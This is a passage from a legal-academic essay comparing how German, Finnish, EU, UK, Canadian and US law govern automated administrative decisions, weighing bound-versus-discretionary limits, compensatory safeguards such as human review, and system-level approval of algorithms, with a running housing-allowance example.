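The most serious problem with the German and South Korean approach is that a legally bound decision can still require a great deal of judgement. German trade law obliges an authority to prohibit a business if its owner proves "unreliable" and the public needs protection. The authority cannot choose the consequence, and because the courts decide for themselves what "unreliable" means, the authority has no margin of assessment either. Yet an official must weigh tax debts, old convictions and signs of improvement to decide whether the owner is unreliable.

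Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest", a phrase that leads to a bound decision but that algorithms cannot apply. Some scholars therefore want to read section 35a as excluding such vague terms too. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer concede with regret that nothing in the section's legislative history supports this reading. The main safeguard is then the requirement of an authorising provision, which lets the legislature exclude these decisions.

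The hardship clause currently says that the city "may" pay if a refusal would cause undue hardship. Because "may" gives the city discretion, section 35a rules out full automation. If parliament changed "may" to "must", the tenant's position would be stronger, since she would have a right to the money. The change would also remove the city's discretion, and with it the section's main obstacle to letting a machine decide, although hardship would be just as hard to judge as before.

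Ferrari Zumbini points out a second difficulty, which is that programming moves discretion into the design of the system. To automate a hospital waiting list, an authority must decide once and for all how much weight to give a patient's age relative to the severity of the illness. In another of her examples, a municipality hires a company to optimise its bus routes. An algorithm that minimises average travel time may move one stop by 900 metres, which improves the network but makes life harder for the people who used that stop. If the company delivers a single plan, its technicians have settled a political question, perhaps without noticing. Ferrari Zumbini suggests asking for several plans with different weightings, so that the authority has to choose between them.

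A ban on automating discretionary decisions would keep software from deciding the waiting list alone. It would not cover the smaller choices, such as how to count overtime, that designers make when they automate a decision where the law leaves no discretion. An official might treat a tenant who worked one extra weekend differently from one who does so every other month, but the program needs one definition for both.

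Defenders of the line can reasonably reply that in a bound decision, such a choice is an interpretation of the law, and the programmer has no more freedom in it than an official would. If a court finds that the city's definition of income is wrong, the city can correct every case at once. An official who misreads the law in her own files is much harder to find. This answer works for errors that reach a court, but it offers little to people who receive the same wrong letter and do not object.

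They can also point out that their line is easy to apply. Citizens, officials and judges can all see whether a statute says "may" or "must", but they could argue for years over how much judgement a case requires. A commentator cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer similarly says of the SCHUFA judgment that whether a human took part is a fairly objective criterion. The commentator argues that how strongly a score influenced the human is less certain and harder to prove, so asking about it can weaken the protection that the court meant to strengthen. Ferrari Zumbini herself calls the German restriction wise where it keeps value judgements away from machines, but she objects that it also excludes many useful applications, for instance in social policy and the allocation of resources.

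### Human, automated and hybrid decisions

Ferrari Zumbini uses a comparison of national reports to argue against lawyers' old assumption that bound acts are suitable for automation and discretionary acts are not. She finds that machines handle some bound decisions from start to finish, such as speeding fines from cameras, while others remain wholly manual because an office lacks money or training. She also finds discretionary decisions, such as the award of some social benefits, in which an algorithm produces a score and an official decides.

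She therefore also distinguishes decisions by who makes them, and wants different safeguards for each of her three categories. Human decisions can stay under the traditional rules. Fully automated decisions, in which no person looks at the individual case, need the strongest protection. She wants transparent code, rigorous testing and strict limits on use beforehand, and easy ways to object and regular reviews of the results afterwards. In a hybrid decision, the authority should make clear which steps the machine performed. An official who departs from a score should explain why, perhaps by naming a factor the algorithm does not include, while one who agrees can refer to the algorithm's criteria.

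That last rule could unintentionally give busy officials an incentive to agree, if disagreeing takes a page of reasons and agreeing takes one line.

Her categories help an authority work out what protection a procedure needs. But she expects each category to include both bound and discretionary acts, so a legislature deciding whether to allow full automation must still ask how much the law leaves to judgement. The Finnish test seems better for this than the German one because it covers judgement in any part of the decision.

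### Where German practice is heading

Fully automated decisions under section 35a have remained rare, which Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer attribute partly to the restrictive law. Decision support has spread much faster, and German law restricts it little. The federal government has listed 79 fields of application for AI, and since 2017 the migration office has analysed refugees' speech to help determine where they come from. The line between bound and discretionary decisions does not limit such tools, so even where a program may not exercise an authority's discretion, it may recommend an outcome to an official who has little time to disagree.

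A recent bill continues in this direction. The federal cabinet approved it in July 2026, and it would let authorities use AI to process asylum applications but leave the final decision to a human, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Bundeskabinett* (2026). The government then sent the bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*, 2026) to the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

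German municipalities are also reported to be piloting AI agents in 2026. These are systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. It is unconfirmed whether any of them decide cases or only assist officials. An agent that issues decisions without an official's approval needs an authorising provision under section 35a, and even then it may not make discretionary decisions. No such provision is needed for an agent that requests missing documents and drafts a letter for an official to approve.

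Bavaria's digital act of 2022 gives authorities more freedom to automate decisions, because it contains none of the restrictions in section 35a. Authorities must instead check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. They must also offer advice and hearings by non-digital means, with contact details that are easy to find. Article 22 of the GDPR still limits what they may automate.

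Austria, which still requires an official's approval for most written decisions, may also move towards a general rule. A 2026 government bill would add a legal basis for full automation to its procedural act and leave open which matters qualify until later, according to the impact assessment published by Parlament Österreich. The notes to the draft mention procedures that start without an application, as already happens with some family allowances. In *KI in der Verwaltung*, a statement for the digital rights group epicenter.works, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) welcome such a framework in principle because authorities already use AI.

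In Germany, section 35a has not changed. The Bundestag's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), passed on 21 May, amends the same Act's provisions on electronic communication, public participation and deemed approval, but not section 35a. The Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026) announced a further bill that would, among other things, make deemed approval the rule rather than the exception. dpa-AFX's *Kabinett beschließt Regel gegen bürokratische Langsamkeit* (2026) reports that the cabinet took a decision in December on developing the Act. A deemed approval requires no decision by an official or a computer, so even without relaxing section 35a, Germany may end up with many more state decisions that nobody has examined. These decisions favour the applicant but may disadvantage neighbours.

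Another plan matters more for people who receive an automated refusal. In Germany, someone who disputes an administrative act must in many cases file an objection with the administration before suing, and this is often the first time an official reads the file. In the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (2025), the federal and state governments agreed to make this procedure the exception from the end of 2027, applying only where a statute expressly requires it. Someone whose application a machine refused might then have to sue before a person looks at her case. In Finland, an authority could not automate the refusal unless it offered her a review by a person.

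## The view that safeguards can replace the human decision-maker

Finland limits what software may decide and gives people a right to have a human correct the result. On a more permissive view, protections like that right can make the limit unnecessary. A machine could then decide even a hardship application if the city explained the decision to the tenant, let her reply and gave her a person to turn to. Lawyers call such protections compensatory safeguards because they make up for the absence of a human decision-maker.

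On this view, an official is a means of establishing the facts, listening to people, giving reasons and correcting mistakes. If safeguards can do all of this equally well, the law seems to have little reason to require an official, unless the state owes people a human decision as a matter of dignity. The argument is therefore mostly about how well the safeguards do these things.

### The argument from American law

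In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that existing law generally allows US federal agencies to use machine learning to decide cases and make rules, if they do so responsibly. Coglianese's *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (2023) applies the argument to an administration that runs largely on software. One of its examples is a system that reads a claimant's medical records and awards disability benefits if the probability that she qualifies passes a set threshold.

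An obvious objection is that Congress gave the power to decide to an agency, not to a computer program. US constitutional law lets Congress delegate authority if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Coglianese replies that an algorithm needs more guidance than that, because its designers must state the objective in mathematical terms, and that it then applies the objective without the corruption or shirking that can occur among thousands of officials. But somebody has to choose the objective. If the city's data scientists train a system to prevent evictions within a year, they have chosen one of several meanings of "undue hardship", and it excludes a family that keeps its flat by going without medicine. The formula makes this choice easier to see, but the data scientists still made it instead of parliament.

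The US Constitution also forbids the government to take away property, which can include a benefit, without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose disability payments the government had stopped without giving him a hearing first. It ruled against him after weighing three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the procedure produces a wrong result, and the probable value of additional safeguards
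- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Coglianese and Lehr reason that the private interest is the same whether a person or a machine decides, so the outcome depends on errors and costs, and machine learning may do well on both. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8 of every 100 eligible hardship applicants, while a tested system wrongly refuses 5. Having an official check every refusal would reduce that to 4 but double the waiting time. Under *Mathews*, the city could reasonably conclude that avoiding one more wrongful refusal per hundred eligible applicants does not justify the delay.

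The test does not inherently favor human decision-makers. But the Court considered the risk of error in cases generally, not in rare exceptions, so the test suits an income limit better than a hardship clause, which exists for the exceptions.

Coglianese argues that an agency can meet its duty to give reasons without explaining how an algorithm reached each result. It can instead describe the type of algorithm and its objective, and show that the results meet that objective at least as well as the existing process does. He compares the algorithm to a thermometer. An official who penalises a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works.

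I̶n̶ hardship cases the comparison breaks down.

Anyone can check a thermometer against another one, but no instrument measures whether a refusal would cause undue hardship. The city could compare the system only with officials' past decisions, and if those officials were too harsh on carers, a system that copied them perfectly would pass. The food company can also dispute a finding that its fridge was at 12 degrees when the limit was 5, but a tenant who hears that a validated model scored her at 0.41 learns nothing she can dispute.

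Coglianese has a stronger case where later events show whether a prediction was right. The US Veterans Administration, for example, adopted a system that predicts which veterans are at high risk of suicide because it did this better than experienced psychiatrists.

American law has also changed since he wrote. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of law in 2024, though it still defers in some other areas, such as environmental analysis. Much of Coglianese's argument still holds, because he relied mainly on deference to technical expertise. Courts may still give an agency some latitude on whether its model is accurate, but they give much less on what a statutory term means, and a model trained on past rulings mixes the two questions. In another 2024 case, *Jarkesy*, the Court moved certain civil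 penalties from agencies to courts and juries, so an agency could not let software decide those penalties, however accurate it was.

### A right to a good machine decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor in Chicago, took the argument further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examined four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, and harm to others. He found that none of them supports a general right. Human decisions can also be inaccurate and hard to explain, and the people affected may have little chance to take part in them. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would cover due process, privacy and discrimination.

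In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of all the people it gives a 30% risk of missing a court date, about 30% should miss it. Huq's right is broader than this, but it is just as hard to apply to hardship, because no later event shows whether the tenant's hardship was really "undue". The tenant would also struggle to prove a violation, because her own refusal shows almost nothing about calibration and she has no access to the thousands of other cases she would need.

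Accuracy may not be enough to make people accept the decisions either. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people ask whether those in power have the right to decide, and want reasons they can follow and a credible review. He does not conclude that a human must make each decision. Where an agency cannot explain every output, he would accept published principles for the system, short letters in plain language and a predictable way to contest the result. However, he is writing about what people believe about authority, and someone could also accept an unlawful refusal because the letter was well written.

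### Two conditions under EU law

In *Evolving AI-based Automation*, Galetta and Hofmann argue that automated decisions can satisfy the EU's existing principles of good administration, provided that a legal basis sets out in some detail what the system can do and the authority gives detailed reasons, especially about the information and data it used.

Like Ferrari Zumbini, they think automation moves discretion into the software instead of removing it, so they want the legislature to define in advance what the system can do. A clause that merely allowed the city to "use automatic equipment" would not be enough. The housing law would presumably have to state which registers the system reads and whether it may refuse hardship applications or only grant them.

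Requiring decisions to include reasons helps with every later check. If the system relied on a care assessment from two years ago, the tenant or a reviewing official can object that the assessment is out of date only if the decision mentions it.

Galetta and Hofmann are more cautious than Coglianese. They call full automation the most controversial and problematic case, and expect most procedures to keep a human at some stage. But they also suggest that EU law might sometimes oblige an authority to automate to fulfil its duties. Because the SCHUFA judgment requires human intervention, safeguards in the EU can allow it to come after the decision but cannot replace it.

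### The four safeguards in UK law

The United Kingdom has put this view into general legislation. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Articles 22A to 22D into the UK's version of the GDPR, and they have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". When an authority takes a significant decision using personal data and without meaningful human involvement, it must have measures that

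- give the person information about the decision
- enable her to make representations about it
- enable her to obtain human intervention
- enable her to contest it

The articles do not specify when the information must be provided or how detailed it must be. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, warned Parliament that authorities might simply publish generic information in an obscure online privacy notice.

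Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, would close much of this gap. Under *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an authority has to explain the particular outcome. It should also name the factors that contributed to the outcome and tell the person how to challenge it when it sends the decision. The human reviewer should have the power to change the result, see all the data the system used and consider any new evidence. The authority has one month to act on a request, or three if the case is complex. Spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the person affected does not initiate them.

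This guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The ICO's *Technology* page schedules the final version for "Winter 2026", and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report dated 13 November, still lists the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

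In its draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO takes the position that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. If the system just applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the human made the decision. The draft also lists refusing a benefit and determining a tax bill as significant decisions, so the regulator clearly does not mean to exempt all public administration. But the city could argue that its income check is like the shop's card check, and that a tenant it refuses therefore has no right to a human review under Article 22C. The tenant would still have any appeal that housing law provides.

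The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A fully automated decision that uses such data, even in part, is lawful only in two situations. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to all the processing on which the decision rests. The second is that there are reasons of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. As in the EU, the restriction would affect the hardship application but not the income check.

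Public Law Project objects that the type of data a decision uses is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The algorithm that downgraded British school-leavers in 2020 used no sensitive data, yet it hurt disadvantaged pupils most. Ordinary facts such as a postcode can also stand in for ethnic origin. The charity wanted the restriction to cover all significant decisions.

Public Law Project also criticised Article 22D, which lets a minister define meaningful human involvement by regulations that Parliament must approve. The minister may also specify which effects count as "similarly significant" to legal ones. Public Law Project fears that the government could use this second power to exempt automatically suspending someone's benefit during a fraud investigation. That example seems doubtful, because suspending a benefit probably has a legal effect, and the minister cannot redefine legal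 effects. The power over human involvement is more worrying, because a broad definition would exempt decisions from the safeguards entirely.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government adjusts the safeguards to the stakes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before they put a system into production. They must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply to systems that support administrative decisions as well as those that make them.

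The assessment is an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, its algorithm, the type of decision, the impact and the data, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The answers produce a score, and the range it falls in determines the impact level. The level also reflects how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed, according to the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A department cannot lower its level by taking the protective measures that the level requires.

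| Level | Expected effects | Peer review | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none, brief and reversible | Not required | The system alone |
| 2 | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system alone |
| 3 | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | At least one expert | A human takes the final decision |
| 4 | Very high and irreversible | Broader expert review | A human takes the final decision |

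Requiring a human decision at the top two levels makes sense because most other safeguards work only after the decision has been made. An appeal can restore a payment that stopped for three weeks, but it cannot undo the harm a person suffered after being deported. Unlike Germany's rule, Canada's policy could allow a machine to make a minor discretionary decision, but it would require a human to make a grave one even if the law left no choice.

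The housing allowance could be assigned level 2 or level 3, depending on how the department answers the questionnaire. The city can pay a wrongly refused allowance later, which suggests level 2, but a family that has lost its flat in the meantime may not get it back, which suggests level 3. Departments have a reason to prefer the lower level, though publication and peer review provide some control over their answers. The level also applies to the whole project, so a tenant for whom a refusal would be disastrous gets the same protection as one who would hardly notice it.

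The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring. They also added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts to the questionnaire.

### The American memoranda of 2024 and 2025

The United States has regulated its agencies' use of AI through White House memoranda. Memorandum M-24-10, from March 2024, applied to AI that affects people's rights. Abiri lists its main requirements as risk management, public consultation, notice, monitoring, and human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. On 3 April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, which directs agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI", according to Caputo.

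The new memorandum keeps testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a route to human review for "high-impact" AI. But it drops the separate duty to notify people of adverse decisions involving AI, and the option to choose a human instead where practicable. Other laws still entitle people to be told that they have lost a benefit, but they may not learn that AI was involved, and so have no reason to ask whether it made a mistake. Caputo reports that agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. Most of these are probably tools for officials, not fully automated decisions.

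The change also shows that safeguards are fragile when they exist only as executive policy. M-24-10 lasted about a year. Canada's directive is also government policy, so a later cabinet could relax it without a vote in parliament, whereas the British safeguards are in an Act.

### Who has to ask for a human

Under a right to human intervention, no official reviews the decision until the person affected asks. She has to open the letter, understand it, suspect an error and write back, perhaps while she is ill or looking after a disabled child. The people hardship clauses are meant to protect are often the least able to do this.

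Suppose the city's system refuses 20,000 applications a year and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly refused tenants asks for a review, and the reviewer always gets it right, 900 errors remain. Public Law Project describes human involvement as a safety net, though "not a panacea", and wants authorities to send people a personal explanation without waiting for a request. This would probably lead more people to ask for a review, but many still would not.

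Supporters of automation reply that checking every case takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes each, checking 20,000 refusals takes almost 1,700 hours. If the city instead reviewed cases only on request, and 1,000 people asked, it could spend an hour and a half on each and still use less time. Public Law Project itself accepts that automated decisions can be quicker, cheaper and more consistent. Galetta and Hofmann cite research showing that Norway already automates most tax decisions about individuals, more than 70% of applications to the state student loan fund and most applications for housing benefit.

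Coglianese reports that Estonia, another common example, saves an estimated 2% of GDP a year by automating many bureaucratic processes. But that figure covers a whole programme of digital government, including online tax filing and record sharing, so it is weak evidence about what the state would gain by automating decisions that require judgement.

An authority could help settle the dispute by measuring what share of errors is corrected by reviews on request and what share officials notice in routine checks. In the example, reviews on request correct 10% of the errors, so routine five-minute checks would do better only if officials noticed more than 10%. Consistency does not settle the dispute, since a system that misreads overtime will misread it for everyone.

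An authority can also start the review itself. British police must already do this in some cases. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, they may withhold the four safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about the decision would harm an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision without being asked, as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. The city could do the same for every refusal within €100 of the income limit. It could also reopen similar cases whenever a review uncovers an error in the system. The ICO recommends monitoring how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a faulty system. But in its draft chapter on safeguards, it does not tell authorities to revisit the cases of people who never complained.

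### What the safeguards leave out

A written explanation can replace an official's reasons fairly well, and may even improve on them if the official used to send standard paragraphs. The right to make representations is a weaker substitute for a hearing. An official who hears the tenant before deciding can still change her mind easily, whereas a reviewer has to admit that the authority was wrong. The refusal also stays in force during the review, while the tenant's rent is still due. Human intervention restores individual judgement, but only for those who request it. A right to contest the decision gives the tenant someone to hold to account, provided that the reviewer's office can change the system as well as the decision in the tenant's case.

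None of the four British safeguards replaces the official's initiative. When the official sees receipts for a child's care in a file about income, she can phone the tenant and ask about them. The tenant may not know about the hardship clause, and so can't ask anyone to apply it. A language model could ask the tenant the same question, but the city would have to build that step into the procedure, which none of the four safeguards requires.

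Coglianese himself expects another gap, a lack of empathy in a highly automated state. He wants agencies to keep letting people deal with a human, express their views and have someone acknowledge their situation. An agency could do this without giving the human any power over the decision. But sympathy from an official who can change nothing may be worth little to someone who has just lost her allowance.

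Officials can also refuse orders. If a minister orders a housing office to reject applications from a particular neighbourhood, hundreds of people have to carry out the order, and some may object, resign or tell a journalist. Coglianese considers it an advantage that software does not depart from its instructions as officials sometimes do. But this also makes an unlawful instruction easier to carry out, and a right to request a review afterwards does little to stop it.

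## The view that the system should be checked, not each decision

All the views so far rely on a person to review at least some individual cases. People who hold a fourth view think this reviewer gives false reassurance, because she seldom catches the machine's errors and her presence helps the authority justify a system it should not be using. They would rather check whether the authority should use the system at all, and whether it works in the office where it will run.

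Green (2021) makes the fullest case for this view in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score in a bail hearing. The term doesn't cover the councils or task forces that govern algorithms more generally, which he would like to strengthen.

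### What 41 policies ask of the human

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 were enacted or proposed laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten were manuals, policies and court rulings on disputed American risk scores in criminal justice and child protection.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a human keeps discretion, among them Canada's directive and the papers on the American risk scores. The remaining seven, such as a Washington State law on facial recognition, call for "meaningful" human input.

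Green argues that people cannot do what any of these policies ask of them. Restricting "solely" automated decisions leaves most of the controversial systems untouched, because in courts and child protection a human already makes the final decision. Such a restriction also tempts authorities to add a nominal human to avoid it. Discretion helps only if people know when to override the system, and he cites experiments and court data suggesting that they usually don't. The policies broadly agree that "meaningful" input requires an official who can disagree with the output, understands the system and weighs all the relevant information, but none gives a standard for telling whether an official meets these requirements.

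He also gives a more general reason, which goes back to research on automation in the 1980s. An authority usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do. The authority then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

This is convincing for a hardship score, but less so for an income check. An official can notice that the register counted a tenant's overtime twice if she has a payslip that the program didn't have, even if she is no better at arithmetic. Green himself cites an evaluation of the child protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. So the value of human review depends a lot on whether the official has information that the program lacks.

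### Permission to use a bad system

Green's other main criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. His chief example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases and about due process, but it let judges consult the score when sentencing if they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

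Green thinks this reasoning is self-defeating. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no point in showing a judge a score that may not change any. The argument isn't quite conclusive, since a score could properly tip a few close cases without dictating any of them. But the court defended the tool by saying it had made no difference, which is a strange reason to use it. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough, and whether an algorithm should influence a sentence at all. If the answer to either question was no, a judge's discretion could not fix the problem.

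The same would apply to the city's hardship predictor. If the city doesn't trust the predictor to decide alone, it should improve it or drop it, because adding an official who agrees with nearly every score doesn't make the predictor any better.

### Humans who only appear to decide

An authority can also mislead people about who is deciding. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human has real influence over a particular case from whether a human appears to have it, two questions that the debate usually treats as one. When a person seems to decide but cannot change the outcome, they call this "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a leftover design feature, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter.

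Their example is a clerk in a vehicle registration office who rejects an insurance card because it is on a phone rather than on paper. The clerk has no authority to make an exception, but because a person delivers the news, the applicant thinks a good argument might help and tries to persuade the clerk. A tenant could make the same mistake if the city's software wrote the refusals and printed an official's name at the bottom. She would plead with the official when she should be challenging how the program defines income.

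Conversely, people sometimes do work that looks automatic. A company that processed campaign finance records for the US Senate used workers to label images before its software read them, and their mislabelling produced widespread errors. Someone who thought a machine had failed would have demanded better software, which would not have helped much.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also see a harm to democracy, because voters cannot argue about whether to automate benefit decisions if they believe that officials still make them. This supports Green's wish for the choice of system to be made openly, but it does not show that officials should stop examining cases. Where a person ought to make the decision, an authority could instead give the clerk real power over it, though this would undo some of the savings that led the authority to automate.

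### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology's reputation.

She draws the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and a newspaper headline two weeks later blamed "human error". But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident.

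American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying. Elish concludes that control has spread across many people and machines while responsibility has stayed where it was. Italy's Law 132/2025 could have a similar effect because it makes the official who decides solely responsible, and she may have to answer for a hardship score that she had no means of checking.

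Green describes a case of this kind in Detroit. Police there arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the vendors had given them such an unreliable tool.

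Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. In administrative law the authority is still accountable to the citizen, and Ferrari Zumbini notes that an algorithm's error can lead to annulment or compensation. A tenant therefore keeps her claim even if the city has found a scapegoat. The harm is more likely to come afterwards, if the city disciplines an official and leaves the system running.

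Not every failure ends this way. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, after months of inquiry, by the time the story became public.

### Justify the system first

Green proposes a two-stage process in which an agency would have to earn permission before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. He doesn't want to remove the humans and let the algorithms run.

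In the first stage, the agency writes a report explaining why the algorithm is appropriate. He argues that some uses, including police facial recognition, should be off limits however accurate the algorithm becomes. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust. It deserves trust only if it passes rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and if its code, training data and development are open to inspection.

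| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm deserves trust** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Algorithm does not deserve trust** | Mainly or only humans decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only humans decide |

If humans will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first in laboratory experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who will use the system. Once the system is running, the agency should keep monitoring it, for instance by tracking whether overrides differ by race. At the time of writing, Green had found no policy that required anyone to test the human and the algorithm together before use. *Humans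 in the Loop* makes the related argument that policymakers should regulate the combined system and not carelessly insert a person into it.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to report on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they already do with draft regulations.

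For the housing allowance, this would divide the work much as German or Finnish law does. But the income check would also have to pass open tests, and officials could see a hardship score only if experiments had shown that they decide better with it.

Such an experiment is hard to design. The city could plant errors in old files, such as a care assessment that belongs to another family, and count how many the officials catch with and without the score. That would measure how well they check facts, but not whether they weigh the hardship properly, because there are no agreed right answers to compare their judgments with.

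Green also wrote before language models could read a whole application. In arguing that algorithms should be kept away from discretionary decisions, he assumes that they follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to an unusual case. Some algorithms no longer have these limits, so the decision to use them now depends more on testing. But Rystrøm and colleagues report that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well AI agents handle administrative tasks.

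### What a test of the whole system can miss

A system can be accurate on average and still treat some people wrongly. Suppose the city's software issues 20,000 refusals a year, and 50 of them go to families caring for a disabled child. If those 50 are all wrong and the rest are right, 99.75% of the refusals are correct. The city could test this group separately, but only if someone had thought of it in advance. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions tend to rely on what can be counted about a person and leave out qualitative facts, which changes the nature of the decision.

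Green's grid partly addresses this point by leaving discretionary decisions mainly to humans, but it doesn't help the tenant whose overtime the register counted twice. The decision in her case needed little discretion, and the program that made it had passed its tests, but she still needs someone to correct it.

This view also faces a legal difficulty, because the right to a hearing and the right to reasons belong to each person. If the city council approves the software after a well-attended meeting, it has not heard the tenant, and it cannot waive her rights. Good test results do not remove the SCHUFA judgment's requirement of human intervention either. Public approval may work against her, because a majority can vote for a system whose mistakes fall on a small and unpopular group.

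Individual rights are also not enough by themselves. Ferrari Zumbini describes a shift from justifying each measure to justifying the automated process as a whole, and points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the fraud accusations could be seen to be irrational only from the overall pattern, not from any one parent's file. System-wide checks and individual remedies find different errors. It therefore seems a mistake to replace individual remedies with system-wide checks, which are a better substitute for the routine countersignature.

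When an agency tests a system on which it has spent two years and several million euros, it wants the system to pass. It also writes the report, chooses the measure of success and may rely on the vendor's figures. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that with general-purpose models, agencies will be tempted to rely on the provider's benchmarks instead of testing the local task. New York City did not do enough local testing before it launched a chatbot to advise businesses, and the chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

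Deliberate abuse is even harder to prevent by testing. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan used a Covid tracking system to stop hundreds of people from travelling to protest about a financial scandal, by giving them red health codes. According to Ferrari Zumbini, no court annulled the measures. A system that passes every test before its launch can still be misused in this way if the only people monitoring it are the ones misusing it.

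Green's public review is meant to counter agencies' self-interest, and it is better than letting them approve their own systems. But he concedes that robust public participation in these decisions remains an open challenge. Few councillors can judge whether a validation study is sound, and most people who might need a housing allowance won't come to the review meeting.

### Four questions that divide the views

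Much of the disagreement among the four views concerns four questions. One is whether anyone can explain a machine's decision well enough to give the reasons the law requires. The case for replacing the official with safeguards depends heavily on the answer, because a tenant cannot contest a decision she does not understand. Ponce Solé doubts that machine-learning systems can provide such reasons, while Coglianese thinks proof that the system works can largely replace them.

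Another question is whether a competent official can verify the output. Requiring a human decision every time works only if officials can do this. The same is true of offering human review on request, because the reviewer has to judge the same output a few weeks later. Green thinks officials usually can't. Limiting automation to bound decisions reduces the problem, though somebody still has to check the facts.

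The views also rest on different assumptions about what happens without an effective check. Appeals may be enough if errors are rare, scattered and easy to reverse, but they are not enough if one mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices and many of those people never object.

An official could check each decision before it is issued, a reviewer or court could check it afterwards, or an elected council or outside auditor could check the system before it goes live. An authority can combine these checks, but trained staff are scarce, and time spent countersigning decision letters leaves less for testing the program that writes them.

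## Whether a machine's decision can be explained as the law requires

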